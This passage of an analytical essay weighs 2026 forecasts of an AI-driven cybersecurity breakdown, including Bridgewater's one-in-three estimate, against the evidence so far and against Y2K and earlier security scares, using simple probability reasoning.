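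Attar and Habib also don't say how much damage "economically destabilizing" means, and they left likely impacts to a later paper. If a sharp fall in share prices and a week of disrupted payments would be enough, one in three is high but not absurd. If the term means a recession, the figure looks much too high. In 2023, Lloyd's gave a combined chance of about 4% for the three versions of its payments scenario. Some increase since then is reasonable, but Bridgewater's figure is more than eight times as large, even if the Lloyd's figure is a yearly chance.

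### Other warnings of a large breakdown

In February 2026, the research firm Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. This would be an accident inside a system that AI helps to run, such as a power grid, so better defences against hackers would not prevent it. The G20 includes 19 countries, and a failure in any one of them would fulfil the forecast, so it could come true even if the risk in each country is low. If each country had an independent 2% chance of such a failure every year, the chance of at least one failure in three years would be about 68%, while the chance in any given country would be about 6%.

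People at AI companies have given shorter deadlines but fewer details. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In mid-November, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, wrote that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and that "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure" (quoted in Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026).

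The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had used similar language in June. They wrote in a joint statement, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*).

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a small conference in October where many people predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within six to twelve months. Some worried that people would have to assume an attacker controlled any internet-connected phone. Several recommended preparing for interruptions to power, water and supplies.

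Surveys of experts are vaguer. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of respondents considered AI a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. The 87% covers concerns about AI in general, so it includes people who fear a crash in AI shares as well as those who fear hackers. In past years the Fed put such questions to only about two dozen people. If this survey was the same size, the rise amounts to about nine people.

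| Forecast | Event | Period | Stated chance | Could events prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February | misconfigured AI shuts down infrastructure in a G20 country | by 2028 | none | yes, if investigators can establish the cause |
| Five Eyes agencies, June | a rapid change in cyber risk | "months" | none | no |
| Companies' open letter, August | AI-enabled attacks on critical services | "months" | none | no |
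| Conference, October | a severely hostile internet | 6 to 12 months | none | only with a definition |
| Bridgewater, November | an economically destabilising attack | one year | 1 in 3 | only with a definition and many similar forecasts |
| Clinton, November | too many flaws to patch critical infrastructure in time | "a few months" | none | hardly, since this is already true of some systems |
| VandeHei and Allen's interviewees, November | constant attacks and frequent outages | 18 months | none | yes, if someone counts outages by fixed rules |
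| Joe Levy of Sophos, November | more new vulnerabilities in 2027 than in 2026 | end of 2027 | none | yes |

The last forecast, which Lee reports, is the least frightening and the easiest to check. Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, expects more vulnerabilities to be recorded in 2027 than in 2026, when the total will be about 115,000 if the year's average pace continues. The 2027 total will be publicly available in January 2028.

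Bridgewater's forecast could become almost as clear if the firm or a forecasting website set a threshold. For example, the question could be whether, by 13 November 2027, a single cyberattack will cause at least $100 billion in losses in one country within three months, according to that country's government or central bank. Everyone would then be estimating the probability of the same event.

### Who gains from a warning?

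Bridgewater makes money by trading on its forecasts. If it buys protection against an attack and other investors then become more worried, it can profit even if no attack comes. But unlike most people who issue warnings, it also loses money if it is badly wrong. The November paper also doesn't obviously suit investors in AI, since Attar and Habib called for a forceful policy response. In July, according to Reuters, Bridgewater's investment chiefs told clients that regulation could destabilise spending on AI.

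AI companies gain more directly, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model, and the same companies sell or give away tools to fix the flaws. Lee mentions the accusation that these companies are "arsonists returning with a bucket", but he thinks it no longer matters whether this is fair, because capable open-weight models are already available to anyone. Schneier and Lie had already made a more serious complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), that a company should not be the only judge of how dangerous its own product is.

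The August letter also had many signatories that sell cybersecurity, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point, according to Techzine. Visa, Mastercard and Citi signed too, and their support is harder to dismiss because they will mostly be buying the extra security, not selling it.

Government agencies have an incentive to issue early, vague warnings, because few people remember a warning about an attack that never comes, but failing to warn of one that does may lead to an inquiry. Politicians may prefer to reassure people. After the November outages, President Trump said, "It's fine." These interests don't determine whether a forecast is true, but they are a reason to give more weight to forecasts with published data and less to those that rest on private conversations.

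### The sceptical case

Many sceptics start from the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Thorsten Rosendahl of Talos, Cisco's research arm, makes this distinction in the title of his review of the third quarter of 2026, which Hendrix and Faler cite. They also note that the data company Dataminr questioned whether the widely feared wave of breaches was arriving. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck called the dangers "overhyped" after finding that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws. Cisco sells security products and would gain from alarm, so doubts from its researchers deserve some extra weight.

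This argument is right about most flaws, but a small share of a much larger number can still be many flaws. If attackers exploited 1.4% of the roughly 48,000 flaws published in 2025, that would be about 670, and the same share of 115,000 would be about 1,600. For the risk to stay level, the share would have to fall as fast as the number of flaws rises. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 came fairly close to showing such a fall, but Google's later figures did not.

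Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, thinks the flood of patches may be passing. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes The Register's summary that the worst may be over. Torvalds is well placed to judge Linux, but it has many skilled developers and was among the first projects that people searched for flaws with AI, so its patches would probably peak before those for a neglected accounting program or a discontinued router. Torvalds and Levy could both be right. A peak in new patches also would not help owners who have yet to install earlier ones.

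The most general sceptical argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that people's use of AI will lag behind what it can do, because organisations are slow to change how they work and are especially cautious where mistakes could kill someone. In cybersecurity, they expect defenders to benefit from the same tools as attackers, as happened with earlier automated bug-finding programs.

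One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow adoption may hurt defenders more than attackers. A criminal can start using a new model immediately, without a safety review, while a hospital may need months to approve a patch. If attackers adopt AI in weeks and hospitals take years, hospitals would face AI-assisted attacks for years before they had AI defenses.

They could answer that attackers are also slower than people assume. Criminals and spies have routines, and most serious incidents in Britain still begin with familiar methods such as phishing. The PHP flaws support this answer, because millions of attempts led to few confirmed break-ins. Evidence from late 2026 makes it harder to defend. Lee reports an FBI warning that attackers using ARTEX, a system that combines several AI models, had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

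Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about the usual pace of change, and a single disaster can happen even when change is slow. Electricity spread over decades, but cities that came to depend on it still had sudden blackouts. Their essay gives good reason to doubt that the whole internet will become unusable by next autumn. It is less relevant to whether one attack on a shared supplier might succeed, and they themselves favour policies that help society withstand and recover from shocks.

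Some officials object to the language more than to the forecasts. Hendrix and Faler counted at least 25 names for the flood of flaws, including "vulnpocalypse" and "patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led vulnerability response at CISA, said in August that a serious threat is harder to act on if it has a silly name and sounds impossible to solve.

### How the warnings of 2026 have turned out

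On 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, The Wall Street Journal told readers to prepare for "Bugmageddon", because AI was finding bugs that hackers could exploit. Bugs have since turned up in large numbers, but hackers have done much less than the name suggests. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its main monthly release in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found.

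"Bugmageddon" referred to attacks in April, but by November it referred to failed repairs. Morrissey (2026), in *WSJ*, describes how the Journal applied the word to the outages at Microsoft and elsewhere, which no hacker is known to have caused. A warning whose meaning can shift like this is very hard to disprove. The forecast of attacks has so far been mostly wrong, but the people who install patches did have too much work, as forecast.

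Anthropic warned in April that Mythos posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap*. Advice from around the same time was to prepare for such abilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months. Attar and Habib date the first open models with serious hacking ability to the summer, within the shortest of those periods. They don't say that these models equal Mythos, so the forecast has come true only in part, but its timing looks more likely to have been too late than too early.

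Yildirim's headline about the Five Eyes statement referred to imminent "catastrophes", a stronger claim than the agencies' own prediction that "breaches will occur". Breaches did occur, and Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn, but there had been no catastrophe by early December. Britain's earlier forecast of a specific effect, a "patch wave", came true within months.

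During the PHP emergency in October, Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, said it felt like 1 March 2020, just before the pandemic lockdowns, and asked whether "internet lockdowns" would follow in a couple of months. Many sites closed for a few hours while they waited for the patch, but nothing like a general lockdown had happened by early December. Achiam was asking a question, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction.

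So far, people have predicted well what AI would be able to do and how many flaws it would find, but they have tended to expect harm too soon. We would expect this if every step from a flaw to a disaster can fail. But the record covers only eight months, and eight months without a disaster are quite likely even if the yearly risk is high.

### What a quiet year would prove

If the risk is the same every month, a one-in-three chance over a year is about 3.3% a month. A 96.7% chance of getting through each month safely gives about a two-thirds chance of getting through all twelve. Three weeks after Bridgewater published its figure, nothing economically destabilising had happened, but even if the figure is right, the chance of three quiet weeks was about 98%.

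Bridgewater expects the risk to grow. If the monthly risk doubled every four months and the total for the year was still one in three, the risk would be about 1.1% in the first month and 7% in the last. The chance of an attack in the first six months would be 10%, compared with 18% if the risk were constant, so six months without an attack would be even weaker evidence against the forecast.

Suppose a second forecaster puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 30, and the year passes without one. The second forecaster gave this outcome a 96.7% chance and Bridgewater gave it 66.7%, so the quiet year favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.45 (96.7 ÷ 66.7). Someone who had trusted the two equally should now be 59% confident in the second. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about eight quiet years in a row to favour the second by 20 to 1.

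A single attack would outweigh the evidence from six quiet years. Bridgewater gave an attack ten times the chance that the second forecaster did, so someone who had trusted them equally should become 91% confident in Bridgewater after one occurred. But the attack would not show that one in three was the right figure, because it would support a forecast of two in three even more strongly.

Forecasts of frequent outages are much quicker to test. At the rate of 100 a year assumed for the November outages, there would be about 25 in three months. If VandeHei and Allen's interviewees are right and the rate doubles, there would be about 50, and the chance of that many at the old rate is far below 1 in 1,000. A careful count could show by the spring of 2027 whether outages are becoming routine, but it would provide little evidence about the chance of a national breakdown.

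People can prepare before the answer is known. VandeHei and Allen advise readers to keep some cash and basic emergency supplies, and Mowshowitz gives similar advice. If supplies cost a household $100 and would save it $5,000 worth of trouble in a long outage, they are worth buying whenever the chance of one is above 2%, a threshold low enough that both forecasters would buy them.

A bank might consider spending $10 million on a backup system that would save it $100 million in a destabilising attack. The system is worth the money only if the chance of an attack during its life is above 10%. If the chance is one in three a year, the bank should build it even if it will last only a year. If the chance is 1 in 30 a year, the system has to last at least four years. People who hold these two forecasts could therefore disagree about whether to build it, but the decision depends as much on how soon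 the equipment will be obsolete as on who is right about AI.

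## How do these forecasts compare with the year 2000 problem and other scares?

In the late 1990s, many people expected computers around the world to fail on 1 January 2000, but very little broke. People now often cite the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, as proof that experts exaggerate. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, instead argues that little broke because experts repaired the systems in time. There is good evidence for parts of both views, but we can't learn much about AI from either. With Y2K, people knew what the flaw was and when it would cause failures, and no attacker was looking for the computers that engineers had missed.

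### The two-digit date flaw

Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits because memory was expensive and a punched card held only 80 characters. They didn't expect anyone to be using their programs in 2000. Alan Greenspan, who led the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, said he had written such programs himself and was proud of the space he saved (quoted in Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*).

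Suppose a bank lent $10,000 on 1 January 1995 at 6% simple interest. Five years later, the borrower owed $3,000 in interest. A program that stored years as two digits would calculate the length of the loan as 00 − 95, or −95 years. The interest would come to −$57,000, as if the bank owed the borrower money. If the program ignored the minus sign, it would charge the borrower 95 years of interest.

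Real programs had the same fault. In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a program stored her birth year as "88" and calculated her age as 92 − 88 = 4. In January 2000, a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day, for renting a film for 100 years.

Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. Or they could use *windowing*, which kept two digits and interpreted, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem, because a program with that window would read 2020 as 1920.

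Each repair was simple, but it was hard to find every place that needed one. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. When Thomas spoke to 60 IT directors from one large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors.

### What people forecast and what happened

The best-known forecast came from Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business. *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998) describes how he raised his estimate of the chance of a severe global recession from 30% in July 1997 to 40% that November and 60% in March 1998. By July 1998 his estimate had reached 70%, according to *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (American Banker, 1998). He thought the US economy could shrink by 5%.

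Yardeni admitted there was "nothing scientific" about his odds. He based them mainly on the US government's slow progress with repairs, because he had no similar reports for businesses. He was right that engineers would fix most systems but miss some important ones. His mistake was expecting the remaining faults to do enough damage to cause a recession. Bridgewater's one-in-three forecast also depends on computer trouble causing economic damage.

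In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, also warned of a high risk of severe disruption to critical services, including delayed payments, grounded flights and power cuts. According to Archives of IT, the research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations.

By early 1999, some forecasts had become milder. A Senate committee expected only "a bump in the road" for Americans and worse trouble abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. But in mid-December 1999, the economist Yardeni was still predicting a steep fall in growth. On 3 January 2000, he said he would admit he was wrong if the next few days went smoothly (IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2005)).

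Nobody knows exactly what the year 2000 repairs cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives a US estimate of about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion spent by the federal government. Other US estimates ranged from $134 billion to $225 billion. A research firm estimated the worldwide cost at $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist estimated it at $500 billion.

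The committee listed many failures, most of them small. They included incorrect water bills, 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware and a one-day delay in $50 million of Medicare payments. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000), GAO's testimony to Congress, describes the failure of a military intelligence system that processed satellite data. The system did not fully recover until 3 January.

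At least one year 2000 fault did serious harm. A computer program used by nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages from January 2000, so more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Staff noticed the error only after a health visitor saw that unusually many babies had the condition.

The records are incomplete, since companies had little reason to report faults they had already fixed, and they sometimes conflict. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns across four countries, whereas the Senate committee, which did not check every report itself, mentions only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants. But a failure large enough to cause a recession would have been very hard to hide.

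### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the year 2000 problem, argues that the repairs prevented serious failures. Engineers could test for failures by setting a computer's clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried it at a car factory in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out.

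These tests were done on unrepaired systems, so they are strong evidence that the flaw was real. They are weaker evidence that a national disaster would have followed, because they don't show how quickly staff could have restored each system or worked without it.

The economist John Quiggin, who publicly doubted the danger in 1999, argues that most of the money spent preparing for the year 2000 problem was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, whose official year 2000 committee first met in February 1999. A British group advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year, but little went wrong there. Small firms and schools that had made few preparations also reopened with few problems. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems that had to run continuously and fixed most others only if they failed, an approach known as "fix on failure".

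Italy made some preparations, but fewer than the United States. Thomas cites estimates by the research firm IDC that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough substitute for the number of computer systems, which nobody had counted. Including earlier years, IDC estimated that the United States spent $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy had spent little before 1999, it got through the New Year for about an eighth of the American cost per line.

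This was partly because other countries had already paid for automated repair tools. In 1996, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but the price fell to a few cents per line as the tools improved. Late starters could also install corrected software from international suppliers, and multinational companies repaired their own systems wherever they operated.

Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done the same instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. That is a fair criticism of a small country's spending, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to develop the tools and fixes first.

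Shared fixes also can't explain why so few *embedded systems*, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and other equipment, failed. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the end of 1999, test results had reduced the estimate to 0.001%. The British government estimated that there were seven billion such systems in 1996. Based on that figure, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to 70,000. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in only about three.

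This is some of the best evidence for Quiggin's view, because most of the chips were harmless before any repairs. But it doesn't show that all the testing was wasted, since people had to test the chips to learn the lower figure.

Lower dependence on computers probably helped some poorer countries avoid year 2000 failures. In 1997, India had 19 telephones per 1,000 people, while Sweden had 679. Staff at a power station in Kazakhstan controlled equipment by hand because there was no money to replace the old systems. This explanation fits Italy much less well, because computers were common there. Quiggin adds that countries with older software should have had more date faults.

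Quiggin also argues that 1999 was a useful early test, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year that year. The research firm Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical failures in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

That tested accounting software well, but not factory controllers, which don't follow the financial year. Quiggin also assumed that earlier date faults, such as those in leap years, had been trivial. Thomas gives a counterexample from 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year. A control program at an aluminium plant subtracted the day's number from 366, got zero when it needed a positive number, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant with the same software avoided the failure because its operators heard about it in time.

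A fault in American shops' card-payment software allows a rough comparison between merchants who made the year 2000 repair and those who didn't. The software's supplier had told its customers in February 1999 to upgrade. More than 7,000 small merchants had not done so by January 2000, and their systems charged customers twice, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. The upgrade clearly mattered, because the fault came from merchants who had skipped it. But fixing the problem after it appeared was inconvenient but manageable for these shops, since more than 5,800 of them had done so by 19 January and card companies soon reversed most of the charges.

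The repairs therefore probably prevented serious failures at some banks, hospitals and power stations, while much of the checking elsewhere was unnecessary. Thomas and Quiggin disagree less than they seem to. Thomas accepts that suppliers exaggerated the threat and made some customers replace equipment that had never contained a clock. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepts that organisations whose critical systems depended on correct dates had good reason to repair those systems.

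The total cost is harder to justify. Yardeni estimated that a recession like that of 1973–74 would reduce US output by about $300 billion. Spending $100 billion solely to avoid that loss is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the recession by more than 33 percentage points. If half the money bought equipment that firms would soon have replaced anyway, the threshold falls to about 17 points. Even 17 points looks like more than the repairs achieved, since countries that prepared less also did well. However, the repairs also prevented smaller losses, which this calculation leaves out.

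Some repairs caused new problems. According to Thomas, a faulty fix disabled the American military intelligence system. An Australian utility introduced a replacement system so badly that it could not send accurate bills and ran out of money. Hurried patches for flaws that AI finds could also cause failures.

### Five other alarms

The flaw in Log4j, described at the start of this account, was also called Log4Shell. The table compares it with four other well-known alarms:

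| Alarm | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Michelangelo virus, 1992 | up to five million computers losing data on 6 March | roughly 10,000 to 20,000 reported cases |
| Conficker worm, 2009 | a mass attack from millions of infected computers on 1 April | no mass attack, though criminals later used some machines for spam and fraud |
| "Cyber Pearl Harbor", 2012 | an attack causing deaths and physical destruction in the United States | nothing on that scale by early December 2026 |
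| Heartbleed, 2014 | theft of passwords and keys from about half a million websites | some thefts, including the details of about 900 Canadian taxpayers |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | attackers taking over business systems of every kind | many attempts and some break-ins, but no known major attack on critical infrastructure by July 2022 |

The Michelangelo estimate came from John McAfee, who sold antivirus software. The publicity led many people to check their computers before 6 March, so it may have prevented some of the damage. Conficker had already done harm by the feared date, grounding some French naval aircraft that January. A coalition of companies had also blocked many of the web addresses from which the worm was due to receive instructions.

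Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would derail trains, contaminate water and shut down the power grid. He gave no date, so another decade without such an attack would not prove him wrong, even though an attack next year would seem to prove him right.

The worst outcome did not happen in any of these five cases or in 2000. Even if the six were a random sample of warnings, such warnings could come true up to about 39% of the time, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of six misses in a row. But the sample is not random, because people remember these warnings as scares precisely because the worst did not happen. After hackers leaked the EternalBlue exploit in April 2017, security experts urged everyone to patch Windows. Nobody calls that warning a scare, because within three months attackers had used the exploit in WannaCry and NotPetya,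 two of the most damaging outbreaks ever.

### How the AI forecasts differ

The outcomes matter less than whether the earlier problems resembled the present one:

| Alarm | Fixed date? | Known flaw? | Fix available in time? | Adversary? | Repeated exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | yes | yes | yes | no | very little |
| Michelangelo | yes | yes | yes | yes, but the virus could not adapt | once a year |
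| Conficker | yes, for one feared step | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Cyber Pearl Harbor" | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Heartbleed | no | after disclosure | on the day of disclosure | yes | until patched |
| Log4Shell | no | after disclosure | partly, as it took several patches | yes | for years, in hidden copies |
| AI forecasts | no | mostly not yet | only after someone finds each flaw | yes | yes, with new flaws |

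The year 2000 problem was much easier to manage because its date was fixed. Managers could not postpone the deadline, and 1 January 2000 fell on a Saturday, so organisations had a weekend to test their systems before most offices opened. Extra staff were on duty to repair faults or switch to manual procedures. The forecasts that Mowshowitz reported give a guess of "6-12 months", and no organisation can keep its emergency staff on duty for half a year. An attacker can also choose a holiday, when few people are at work.

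Engineers in the 1990s knew what kind of mistake to look for, and could test their fixes by setting a computer's clock forward. Dash writes that today "we don't know which of our systems are still using two digits". The nearest equivalent to setting the clock forward is running an AI model on one's own software to search it for flaws, but if the model finds none, a better one might still find some. Replacing old encryption is more like the year 2000 problem, because organisations broadly know what to replace and have official deadlines.

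The biggest difference from the year 2000 problem is that attackers adapt. By October 1999, the US government reported that 99% of its most important systems were ready, up from 19% in August 1997. A date fault in the remaining 1% mainly endangered the services that relied on those systems. An attacker can search for unrepaired systems and use them to reach the rest. NotPetya, for example, spread from a single unpatched machine to patched ones. In October 1999, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* called the year 2000 work a major test, but added that continuous protection against hostile attacks would involve "a much broader array of issues".

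Risks also add up when they recur. A 5% chance of disaster every month would mean about a 46% chance over a year. The PHP emergency and the Java flaw came less than a month apart, so organisations may face such risks often, but the chance of disaster from each could be far below 5%.

The AI forecasts are less frightening than the year 2000 problem in some ways. The date flaw could have struck thousands of organisations within a day without anyone doing anything. Attackers have to choose targets, adapt their exploits and avoid detection, and most have little to gain from stopping everything at once. Defenders can also repair a newly discovered flaw before every attacker has learned to use it. Thomas found that supply chains had more spare capacity in 2000 than people had expected, and spare capacity also limits the damage from an attack.

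### Why a quiet outcome is hard to interpret

The economist W. Brian Arthur told a parable about this in January 2000, in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (Arthur, 2000). Just before the year 1000, a German town hires "rat preventers" at great expense because of a rumour that rats are coming. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they wasted their money. This is the *prevention paradox*, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed.

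Suppose a threat is equally likely to be real or a false alarm, and that repairs would have a 90% chance of preventing a disaster if it were real. If repairs are made and no disaster follows, the probability that the threat was a false alarm rises only from 50% to about 53%.

We can learn much more from unrepaired systems. Suppose a group of them had only a 20% chance of escaping serious trouble if the threat were real. If that group got through the New Year without serious trouble, the same person should become 83% confident that the threat was a false alarm. This is why Quiggin's evidence from Italy and small firms is useful, but the groups differed in how much they depended on computers and how much they had benefited from other people's repairs.

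A fair comparison of repaired and unrepaired systems would need similar systems and a random choice of which to repair. In 1999, a government could have taken 2,000 small firms that used similar software, paid for repairs at 1,000 of them chosen at random, and recorded the failures in both groups. If 30 unrepaired firms and 10 repaired ones had a serious failure, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials. The government could then have compared the cost of the 20 extra failures with the cost of the 1,000 repairs. Nobody ran such a trial, and Australia's official report on its programme was only 17 pages.

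To test a forecast about AI, researchers could put realistic decoys online and randomly choose which to patch, since it would be wrong to leave a real hospital's network unpatched. Frequent break-ins at the unpatched decoys would suggest that patching had protected the others, as with the servers left unpatched after the PHP emergency, and the random choice would make the comparison fairer.

Attackers' choices complicate this comparison. If nearly every real system is patched, criminals may not bother to write an exploit, and then the unpatched decoys won't be attacked either. Researchers would therefore also need to compare flaws that owners patched quickly with equally serious ones that they patched slowly. If the slowly patched flaws led to many more break-ins, that would suggest that fast patching had prevented attacks in a quiet year. If neither kind led to many, the alarm would seem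 exaggerated, at least for attackers with the tools available that year.
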